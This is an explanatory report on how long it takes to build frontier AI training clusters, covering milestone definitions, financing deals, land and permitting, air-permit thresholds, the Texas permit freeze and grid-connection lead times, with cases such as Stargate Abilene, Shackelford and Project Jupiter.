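# How long it takes to build a frontier AI training cluster, from investment decision to first training run

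## What the lead time measures

The lead time is the time from the decision to invest in a frontier AI training cluster until the cluster can run a large training job. Such a cluster is a large set of computers that work together to train the most capable AI models. The biggest occupy campuses of several data center buildings, hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and draw from hundreds of megawatts to more than a gigawatt of power. A gigawatt is roughly what the city of Seattle uses on average. A single campus can cost tens of billions of dollars.

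Published figures for the same campus can differ by more than two years, mostly because people start and stop the clock at different events.

### What has to be built

A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute. The chips are installed in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

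The chips also need a network to exchange data during training. The *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) from Hot Chips, a chip design conference, recommends plain copper cable wherever it will reach, about one meter, and optical links for longer distances. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants, or both, usually with diesel generators as backup.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that all this costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking cost $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion.

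A project goes through roughly the following steps, many of which overlap:

1. The company and its lenders commit the money.
2. A developer buys or leases the land.
3. Local and state authorities issue permits for construction, air quality and water.
4. The developer applies for a grid connection, orders its own generators, or does both.
5. The future owner of the chips orders them, and the developer orders transformers, chillers and other equipment that takes long to arrive.
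6. Contractors clear the ground and put up the shell, meaning the structure, walls and roof.
7. Contractors fit out the shell with power, cooling and racks.
8. Engineers commission the power and cooling systems, testing them under load before any computers depend on them.
9. Technicians bring up the cluster by cabling, configuring and testing the racks until they work as one machine.
10. During bring-up they also burn in the hardware, running it hard so that weak parts fail before training begins.
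11. The AI developer starts the first large training run.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The lead time for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, depends on which event counts as the start. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus for Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Vantage announced the project in August 2025 and said that construction had already begun. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the first land clearing to August 1, 2025, while Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a profile from a firm that tracks energy projects, puts the clearing in September and the groundbreaking in December. These sources give at least three possible starting dates within five months, all later than the decision to invest, whose date nobody has published.

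The possible end points lie much further apart:

| Event that stops the clock | Date | Months since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the first building, target of Vantage Data Centers | Second half of 2026 | 11 to 17 |
| Construction of the first building complete, state filing | February 2027 | 18 |
| First building operational, estimate by Epoch AI | August 2027 | 24 |
| All ten buildings operational, estimate by Epoch AI | November 2028 | 39 |

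Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) points out that "delivery" refers to the handover of a completed building to the tenant, when the data center is not yet fully operational. The word is easy to misread, and RCR Wireless' *Vantage Data Centers plans $25B AI campus in Texas*, a trade press article about the announcement, gave the same target as the date when the first building was expected to be "operational".

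Speed records also depend on which milestone is used. At Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, the first shell was complete in December 2024, six months after land clearing began, according to Cleanview. The building took about ten more months to become fully operational. Some people in the industry measure "time to power" instead. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for a shell in most US markets but cites a national average wait of four years for power.

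Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines lead time as the time from planning a project to build a new AI model until the model's deployment. This period ends after a cluster is ready to train, because the model still has to be trained and released. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that the term is "tricky to define" more precisely. For a chip factory, for example, lead time starts when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it and ends somewhere between the first chips and full production. Epoch AI argues that larger investments take longer under any of these definitions. That may well be right, but comparing 18 months at one campus with 24 at another requires using the same definition for both.

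The lead time naturally starts at the investment decision, when a company commits to spending the money. Companies are least likely to disclose that date, so outside observers usually start from land clearing instead. This leaves out any earlier time spent on financing, land and permits, and the resulting durations are best read as minimums for the full lead time.

### How Epoch AI dates a campus

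Much of the dated evidence on large campuses comes from Epoch AI, whose database covers 96 data centers. For the timelines of gigawatt campuses, Epoch AI uses three milestones:

- Construction start is the first visible land clearing or construction, confirmed by satellite images or local permits.
- First operational is the first sign that a site has a live electrical load or is running. The evidence is either an official document or an image of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
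- One gigawatt is the earliest point at which the whole campus can draw at least 1 GW, including cooling. More buildings may still be under construction.

Satellite images show when land clearing begins, when roofs go on and when chillers appear. Permits give details that the images can't show. For example, an air quality permit lists the backup generators and their capacity. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for one Shackelford building lists a start in November 2026, completion in April 2028 and a cost of $1.15 billion. Company statements, from earnings calls to posts by executives, provide some of the remaining details.

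Epoch AI often has no direct sign that a building has started running. In those cases, it assumes that the building becomes operational 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fit-out, rack installation and networking, and pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. This is reasonable, but it means that some "first operational" dates already contain an assumption about how long fit-out takes, which makes them unsuitable for measuring fit-out. The Shackelford estimates have the same problem, because Epoch AI adds a flat six months to each completion date in the state filings.

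Low-resolution images arrive about every three days in clear weather, but high-resolution ones are sporadic. Epoch AI had two of Shackelford by July 2026.

Power estimates are uncertain too. Researchers count the cooling units, use each unit's type and fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, and infer the power of the computers inside. The true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate, depending on the fan speed the operator chooses. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and its estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause larger errors. An early analysis of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

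Some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power, and others once its computing clusters are online. "Delivered" also varies in meaning. When Oracle said in September 2026 that six of Abilene's eight buildings had been "delivered", Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and does not operate the facility. Vantage, by contrast, uses "delivery" at Shackelford to mean handing over an empty or nearly empty building.

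Abilene also shows how such estimates change. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings there as operational. Later that month Oracle stated that 200 MW was running, about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings began operating in May, based partly on fewer cars being parked beside them.

Epoch AI expects its operational dates to be right to within three months 80% of the time for sites that have held or will hold the record for computing capacity. For other sites, the margin is six months. A two-month gap between two campuses is therefore weak evidence of which team built faster.

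### Facility power, IT power and H100-equivalents

Two measures of a data center's size are also easy to confuse. IT power is the electricity available to the servers, network and storage. Facility power is everything the data center can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by a factor for overhead at full load, which by default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else.

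At Shackelford, for example, Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power, and multiplying by a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4 gives about 2 GW of facility power. The high ratio fits the site, since Epoch AI notes that Texas summers are hot and that closed-loop cooling, which saves water, uses more energy than evaporative cooling. Cleanview lists the campus at 2.58 GW, the combined capacity of the gas engines in its air permit. The campus will run without a grid connection, so the extra capacity presumably covers for engines that are broken or under maintenance.

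Measuring facility power instead of IT power can move a milestone by months. Each Shackelford building has 140 MW of IT power. The campus is projected to pass 1 GW of facility power in April 2028, with its sixth building, and 1 GW of IT power that October, with its eighth.

Neither figure says how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more work per watt. For that, analysts use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match the site's peak performance:

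H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed, which real training runs don't reach. One building at Abilene holds about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to 127,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per chip. Shackelford should have 1.7 times the IT power of Abilene but about 3.6 times the computing capacity, because it will open later and use newer chips. For many sites, the chip type is a guess based on recent sales.

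### Critical path and float

Adding up the durations of all the steps would greatly overstate the lead time, because many run at the same time. The critical path sets the finishing date. *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Float is the amount of time a step can slip before it delays the finish.

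Suppose a building will take 15 months and its power supply 20, and the computers need both. Power is on the critical path, and the building has five months of float. Finishing the building two months early would not start the cluster any sooner, but a two-month delay in power would delay the cluster by two months. If construction falls more than five months behind while power stays on time, the building becomes the critical path instead.

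A record time for one step can therefore be misleading. Putting up the building shell in six months shortens the lead time only if the project would otherwise have been waiting for the shell.

### Opening building by building

Large campuses open in stages. Each building gets its own fit-out, commissioning and racks, and the first can be in use while contractors are still pouring foundations for the last. At Shackelford, the tenth building is projected to open about 15 months after the first.

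Training can begin well before a site is finished. The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, and OpenAI had begun early training there by July 22, according to its *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). That was about two months before the first building is estimated to have become fully operational. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.5 at the site, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, while much of the campus was still unfinished.

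A larger training run needs more of the campus to be ready before it can start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the leading data centers of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A single building at Abilene now exceeds that, so a run that would have filled the largest data center of 2024 could start as soon as the first building worked. A run that needs half a million H100-equivalents would have to wait for the fourth. Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks* reports that Abilene's eight buildings are meant to share one network, which would allow a run across the entire campus. A company may still divide its chips among several jobs, and Epoch AI cautions that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

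## Committing the money, acquiring land and getting permits

An investment decision becomes binding through contracts, mainly a lease for the building, a loan to construct it and an order for the chips. Companies often announce a campus before any of these contracts exist. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Its suppliers and their lenders arranged much of the debt for this investment in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

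### Who owns the land, the buildings and the chips

A hyperscaler that builds for itself can own everything. AI developers such as Anthropic don't have enough cash for that, so they rent much of what they use, and several companies end up owning parts of the same cluster. Anthropic's deal separates the data centers from the chips:

- **Data centers.** A developer contributes a site with access to power and permits, and sets up a company for that one project. The project company borrows the construction money, owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack then supplies the space and power to Anthropic.
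- **Chips.** Another company, AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. It leases them to Anthropic for five years.

Lawyers call such a company a special purpose vehicle because it exists for a single transaction. It holds only that transaction's assets, contracts and debts, so lenders know what they are lending against.

### How a lease lets a developer borrow

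An unfinished data center earns nothing, and its developer may be a fairly small company. Lenders are interested in the rent that a tenant has promised to pay once the building is finished. The financing usually goes like this:

1. The tenant signs a lease for many years, with rent starting when the developer delivers the building.
2. Banks, insurers and private credit funds lend the project company money against that future rent.
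3. If the tenant has a short financial record, a larger company guarantees part of the payments.
4. The project company spends the loan on construction.
5. After delivery, the rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the building.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites for Anthropic, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes toward the debt. Google's guarantee takes effect only when the lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders if the buildings are finished late. TeraWulf carries that risk because it has committed to fund their completion.

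Epoch AI lists the debt for all five sites. The last column divides it by IT power:

| Site | IT power | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
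| Total | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

The average of $10.6 billion is close to Epoch AI's general estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility works. Loans therefore seem to cover most of the construction cost, and a developer can't build much without them.

The loans for the chips are larger. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which they pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPUs go into use, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, with its losses reportedly capped at $29 billion. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would be about $660 million more each year. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only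 part of that difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first.

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI computing. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Other deals have followed the same pattern, including a $15 billion financing package for a site in Hubbard, Texas, where Google guarantees billions of dollars in lease and electricity payments for Anthropic, according to the news site Forkast.

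### Why projects stall without a creditworthy payer

Epoch AI's conclusion applies only if a richer company guarantees the payments. Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out AI chips, had a contract with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 but no such guarantor.

In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW of capacity in West Virginia, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). Microsoft had earlier held a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW at the same campus. Forkast reports that the letter wasn't binding and that Microsoft withdrew that summer.

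Nscale then filed to sell shares in New York. Its September filing valued the Anthropic agreements at up to $44.6 billion and disclosed that nobody had yet committed to finance them, as Rijo reports in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. It also had $5.5 billion of debt, according to Dina's *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026).

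Anthropic's payments to Nscale depend on delivery and on the service being available, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic can also leave the contract if Nscale's financing isn't in place by a set deadline, according to Financial Times reporting on Nscale's filings, which Dina recounts in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (2026). This puts Nscale in a difficult position, because lenders want a committed tenant before they lend, but Anthropic's commitment depends on the financing.

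A guarantor could solve the problem. In late October The Information reported that Nvidia, already an investor in Nscale, was in talks to guarantee the value of the 460 MW building. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the site and help sell it and lease it to someone else. Nobody had signed the deal when Dina described it. By early December Nscale was considering postponing its share sale to the first quarter of 2027, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The company still has to raise at least $30 billion for the Anthropic project, more than 100 times its annualized revenue in the first half of the year.

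Anthropic is the final customer both here and at the five sites Epoch AI studied. The clearest difference is that Google and Broadcom had agreed to cover losses at those five sites.

Wealthy tenants can also pull out. In November CNBC reported that Microsoft was cutting its list of "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to concentrate on a few suppliers and its own data centers. According to Blanco's summary in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (2026), Microsoft had already declined to renew contracts with Oracle and with Nscale in Texas. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, adds that Microsoft had been switching off the rented Oracle capacity for months. A lender to a site with a short lease therefore has to guess whether the tenant will renew.

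Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed construction delays at neoclouds for lower-than-expected spending on AI infrastructure, and the company cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

In October Microsoft also ended its agreement to rent capacity at Nscale's planned site in Loughton, England, because of problems with the power supply. Nscale had intended to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there by the first quarter of 2027, but grid officials told it that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s, as Wheatley reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). Nscale is looking for other sources of power. A developer that loses its tenant also loses the rent it would have borrowed against.

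### Finding and securing land

Going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers through satellite images and local filings. At Shackelford, Epoch AI expects 24 months from land clearing to the first operational building. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since four years is the slow end of a range that covers many kinds of projects, but the difference gives an idea of how much time a project can take before land clearing begins.

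A good site needs a large supply of electricity or gas, enough land for several buildings, and a local government that will allow them. Before buying the land, the developer can pay a fraction of its price for an option, which gives the right to buy it at an agreed price before a certain date. The developer can then find out whether the site can get power and permits, and drop it if it can't.

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following:

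- Control of the land, through a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease or an exclusivity agreement
- A definite source of power, either a grid connection or equipment for on-site generation
- Approved permits for construction and, where the site has its own power plant, for air pollution

Many announced projects have no committed money, land or permits. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer, tenants and partners. A year later Knuhtsen and colleagues had found no further news of the project.

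Established operators keep several sites in reserve, a practice called land banking, and move to another if the first runs into trouble. Companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf sell or lease "powered land", which already has a grid connection or will have one soon. Anthropic and Fluidstack avoided much of the wait by working with several developers that already controlled suitable sites. Converting an existing building can also save time, as xAI did with a warehouse for its first Colossus cluster.

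A company can shorten its lead time by buying or renting a site that already has permits and power, though someone else may have spent years preparing it. The company can therefore report a very short build time, which is a poor guide to how long another company would need starting from bare land.

### Zoning, building and water permits

If the zoning rules for a site don't allow a data center, the developer has to ask the county or city for a rezoning, which normally means public hearings and a vote by elected officials. Local officials also check the construction plans before they issue building permits. The project may need separate approval to draw water for cooling and to discharge it afterwards.

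The time needed to get these permits varies across the United States, because each state, county and city has its own procedure, and objections can add hearings. As a rough guide, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025, when it still lacked many approvals, and the county approved the project 14 months later, in April 2026. Cloudburst had already broken ground on a first phase of 50 MW in November 2025. It originally planned to finish that phase in the third quarter of 2026, a target that Knuhtsen and colleagues say was unrealistic from the start.

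Permitting can thus overlap with early construction, at least for part of a campus. Starting early is risky, because officials may refuse the remaining permits or demand changes. Changing the project can also cause delays. The data center company Core Scientific decided to add 70 MW to a campus in Denton, Texas, and later told investors that the expansion and redesign had created several permitting problems.

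Operators with a long local history usually have an easier time getting permits. They know the officials and land-use lawyers, and some pay for public works. Microsoft, for example, put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it back to the city for $10 a year.

### The 250-ton threshold for air permits

A data center with its own gas power plant also needs an air permit before it can build the plant. The length of the review depends on how much the plant could pollute. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year generally counts as a major source. (The limit is 100 tons for some types of plant, including large steam power plants, and can be lower where the air already violates federal standards.)

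The owner of a major source has to model its effect on the surrounding air and install the best available pollution controls. Once the application is complete, the regulator has up to a year to decide. A plant under the threshold goes through a simpler state review.

Regulators look at what a plant could emit if it ran at full capacity all year, unless its permit contains an enforceable limit. Developers can therefore stay below 250 tons by installing cleaner equipment, building a smaller plant, or accepting a cap on emissions or operating hours. They can also divide the plant in two and apply for each half separately, but this method is the most open to challenge because federal rules normally treat neighboring plants of the same type and under the same control as one source.

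### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Oracle plans to rent Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus of about 2.5 GW in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and use it for OpenAI. The developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion. The public schedule had construction starting in the last quarter of 2025 and operations a year later.

The campus was going to get its electricity from two separate gas-fired microgrids, East and West. The New Mexico Environment Department received both applications on November 17, 2025. Each asked for a cap just below the threshold for nitrogen oxides, as Knuhtsen and colleagues found in the filings:

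| Microgrid | Requested cap, tons a year | What the state found it could emit |
|---|---|---|
| East | 248.90 | Up to 521 |
| West | 249.97 | Up to 388 |

Counted as a single plant, they would have had a cap of almost 499 tons, about twice the 250-ton threshold. In December the state returned the applications as incomplete because it considered the caps too close to 250 tons to be enforceable, given how much the plants could emit. The choice of equipment still depended on what was available to buy, and the West application listed 34 turbines of two makes.

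The state accepted the applications as complete on January 22, 2026, and aimed to decide by April 22. In March it moved that date to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to amend the filings. The change extended the planned length of the simpler review from five months to eight, counting from the first filing. The new date was still six months before the legal deadline for a major source whose application was complete on January 22.

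Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27, before the decision, and applied to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it in an engine or turbine. The switch cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year, far below the threshold. The air permit was no longer the main obstacle, but fuel cells on this scale need up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the pipeline to deliver it did not exist.

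#### The pipeline

The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed in September 2025 to begin deliveries by August 15, 2026. It applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in January for a fast-track approval. Three things went wrong in the following months:

- On March 20 the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land.
- On April 13 FERC's own staff objected because the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern had 30 days to fix this and didn't manage it.
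- On May 15 FERC opened a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed.

The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route again on July 15. She wrote that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and objected to its emissions and burden on the state's water. In August, Transwestern postponed the start date to February 1, 2027, according to Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

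On September 24 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) that the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus isn't online by the target date in 2028, but that Oracle isn't trying to leave the deal. If the gas is late, the developer may therefore have to wait for its money. Blue Owl, the investment firm whose subsidiary is building the campus, said the notice doesn't change the financial commitments to the project.

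#### When Jupiter might open

| Source | Date given | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Original public schedule | Last quarter of 2026 | Operations begin |
| Oracle, June 2026 | First half of 2027 | Delivery to the customer |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | 2029 | First power |
| Target date reported in September 2026 | 2028 | Campus online |

Oracle said in September that Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule", but it isn't clear which schedule it meant. The 2027 date may be for the first building and the 2028 date for the whole campus, or the plan may have slipped between June and September.

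SemiAnalysis's estimate predates the new pipeline date of February 2027. Unless the land commissioner changes her mind or someone finds a way around her decision, that date looks very optimistic and 2029 is the safer guess for the opening. Transwestern set the date a month after the second refusal, having told FERC that it had no other workable route. If gas did arrive in February 2027, opening in 2028 would look feasible.

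The original plan allowed about a year from the start of construction to the start of operations. The pipeline alone is already behind schedule by almost half that time.

### Local opposition, moratoriums and the Texas freeze

Opponents slowed Project Jupiter through comments, hearings and interventions in the FERC case. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely stops a project of this size once it has money and is under way, but usually adds months to permits and rights-of-way. Proposals that still need a rezoning are much easier to stop. Developers have withdrawn plans in more than 20 states, often before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a formal rejection. They may then submit a changed design or move to a county more likely to approve the project. Some choose previously developed land, or land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals.

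A moratorium goes further and freezes new permits for a whole area, usually while officials study the effects on water, electricity and the local economy. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratorium bills, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted moratoriums. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

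Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that these measures mostly affect places where developers had planned little. The four Indiana counties had no data centers, and SemiAnalysis's forecast included only early-stage projects there. In all of Maine, developers had planned less than 5 MW. A ban in such places gets press coverage but hardly changes how much capacity opens in the next year or two. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast to investors, so it has an interest in defending it, but the argument fits its examples.

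Texas is a different matter, and its freeze came three months after the article. The state has some of the largest campuses in the country, including Abilene and Shackelford. It acted in two steps:

1. In August 2026 a pause on grid connections took effect. It did not reach projects that generate their own power.
2. In September Governor Greg Abbott ordered a stop to all new environmental permits for data centers until state grid and water agencies finish their audits. This order does cover projects with their own power plants.

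*Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as applying to new environmental permits, which is narrower than a ban on construction. A campus that already has its air permit, such as Shackelford, could presumably continue, although an expansion might need a new one. Developers who hoped to avoid the grid queue by generating their own power can no longer do so, because on-site plants need air permits.

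The order has affected Project Kilby, a gas-fired power plant of about 2.67 GW near Pecos in West Texas. Chevron is developing it with Joulent to supply a Microsoft data center. Chevron signed a 20-year power agreement with Microsoft in June 2026 and planned to make its final investment decision by the end of the year. Semafor reported on October 1 that the decision could slip to 2027 because of the freeze.

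Chevron still expects first power in 2028. Early earthworks were under way in October while the developers finished their construction contracts and waited for permits, which Joulent's chief financial officer expected to get. If the date holds, the schedule had some slack for permitting. But Chevron has reasons to sound confident, and how much slack remains depends on when the audits end.

Kilby also shows how far the formal decision can lag behind the real commitments. By October the developers had a 20-year commitment from a customer and earthmoving was under way, but they had not made a final investment decision. A lead time counted from that decision would leave out everything the project had done since at least June.

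## Connecting to the grid

New grid connections usually take longer to build than the data centers they serve. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026), a review of how data centers get their electricity, puts construction at 18 to 36 months and grid work at 5 to 10 years. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim et al., 2026) gives 12 to 24 months for the data center and 3 to 7 years for new power plants and transmission lines. By either estimate, if construction and grid work start together, a campus that depends on new lines will have finished buildings at least a year before it has full power.

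A large campus connects to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. It usually deals with both the local utility, which owns the lines and builds the connection, and a regional grid operator, which runs the wider network and checks that it can carry the extra demand. The regional operator is PJM in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, ERCOT in most of Texas, and SPP in much of the central United States.

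### From application to energization

A request for grid power goes through six steps:

1. The customer applies, stating how much power it wants, where and from when, and pays a deposit toward the study.
2. Engineers simulate the network with the new load. They look for overloaded lines and unstable voltages, and list the upgrades that would fix them.
3. The customer and the utility sign an agreement on the upgrades, the dates and who pays.
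4. They order transformers, breakers and other equipment.
5. Contractors build the substation, where the campus meets the transmission network, and any new lines.
6. Engineers test the connection and energize it, meaning that they switch on the power.

In SPP, a large customer pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if engineers have to simulate very fast electrical disturbances, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). These amounts are tiny next to the roughly $38 billion cost of a gigawatt campus.

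The later steps take much longer than the paperwork. The table below combines three sources. *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026) gives the study times that PJM was proposing in August. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) lists lead times for equipment. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for new lines, which applies to advanced economies in general.

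| Step | Time | What has to come first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks of feasibility | 3 months | Complete application, control of the site | Bielak |
| Full network study | 8 months | Feasibility checks | Bielak |
| Final agreement | 1 month | Full study | Bielak |
| Main transformers | 36 to 52 months | Only an order and a payment | Ghosh and colleagues |
| High-voltage breakers | 12 to 57 months | Only an order and a payment | Ghosh and colleagues |
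| New transmission lines | 4 to 8 years | Study, agreement, route and permits | Wu and colleagues |

Energization can begin only after all the other steps are finished. It has no standard length, and Song and colleagues warn that unexpected results in the final tests can cause further delays.

If a customer waits for the 12-month study to finish before ordering transformers, the transformers arrive 48 to 64 months after the application. That is close to the 48 to 60 months that Ghosh and colleagues give for a complete grid connection. Ordering the transformers on the day of the application would save up to a year, unless the campus also needs new lines, which a utility is unlikely to start on before the customer has signed.

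#### Who pays for the upgrades

The agreement can be contentious because utilities normally recover the cost of upgrades from all their customers. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of the PJM grid, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. Buckeye has a reason to stress the figure, since its members pay part of the bill. But $1.2 billion per gigawatt is about 3% of the cost of a campus, and a developer would probably pay it gladly to get power a year sooner. Utilities worry more about building the upgrades for a customer who never arrives.

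Some customers also pay for new power plants. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the utility Entergy is adding three gas plants totaling 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power. Xie and colleagues report that Meta's contract covers the revenue Entergy needs for them.

### Transformers and breakers

Main transformers lower the voltage of the transmission lines to a level that the campus can distribute to its buildings. High-voltage breakers cut the current during a fault. In the design by Ghosh and colleagues, each transformer lowers the voltage from 345,000 to 13,200 volts and can carry roughly 300 MW. A campus drawing 1 GW would need at least four, and probably a spare.

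Other parts of the substation arrive sooner. Disconnect switches, which isolate equipment for maintenance, take 10 to 18 months, structural steel 3 to 12 months, and medium-voltage breakers 4 to 6 months. These items can therefore slip by a year or more without delaying the project, which is still waiting for its transformers. Lead times for high-voltage breakers vary widely. Breakers quoted at 12 months are unlikely to delay the project, but those quoted at 57 months will arrive after everything else, including the transformers.

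Lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. Demand has outgrown factory capacity and the supply of the special steel used in transformer cores. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) includes high-voltage breakers among the products with backlogs of several years.

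The simplest way for buyers to shorten the wait is to order equipment before the study is complete. The utility may then ask for a different voltage or turn the site down, but a company with several campuses can reduce that risk by using the same transformer design at all of them and sending the units wherever they fit. Engineers can also choose equipment that is easier to get. For example, Ghosh and colleagues prefer open-air breakers for the medium-voltage part of the substation because metal-enclosed ones take longer to arrive.

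Developers can also reuse a site that already has a substation, such as an old factory, a retired power plant or a bitcoin mine. Riot Platforms' mine in Corsicana, Texas, has 400 MW in its first phase, enough for two or three buildings like those at Shackelford. The new owner can normally use only the old connection's capacity and has to request any more. The number of such sites is also limited, and developers will take the best ones first.

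### How long customers wait

Researchers know much more about how long power plants wait for grid connections than about how long large customers, such as data centers, wait. Grid operators publish the queues for power plants, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects the dates. Large customers mostly apply to local utilities, which follow different procedures and often keep the requests confidential. Nobody has a comparable national record of when data centers applied and when they got power.

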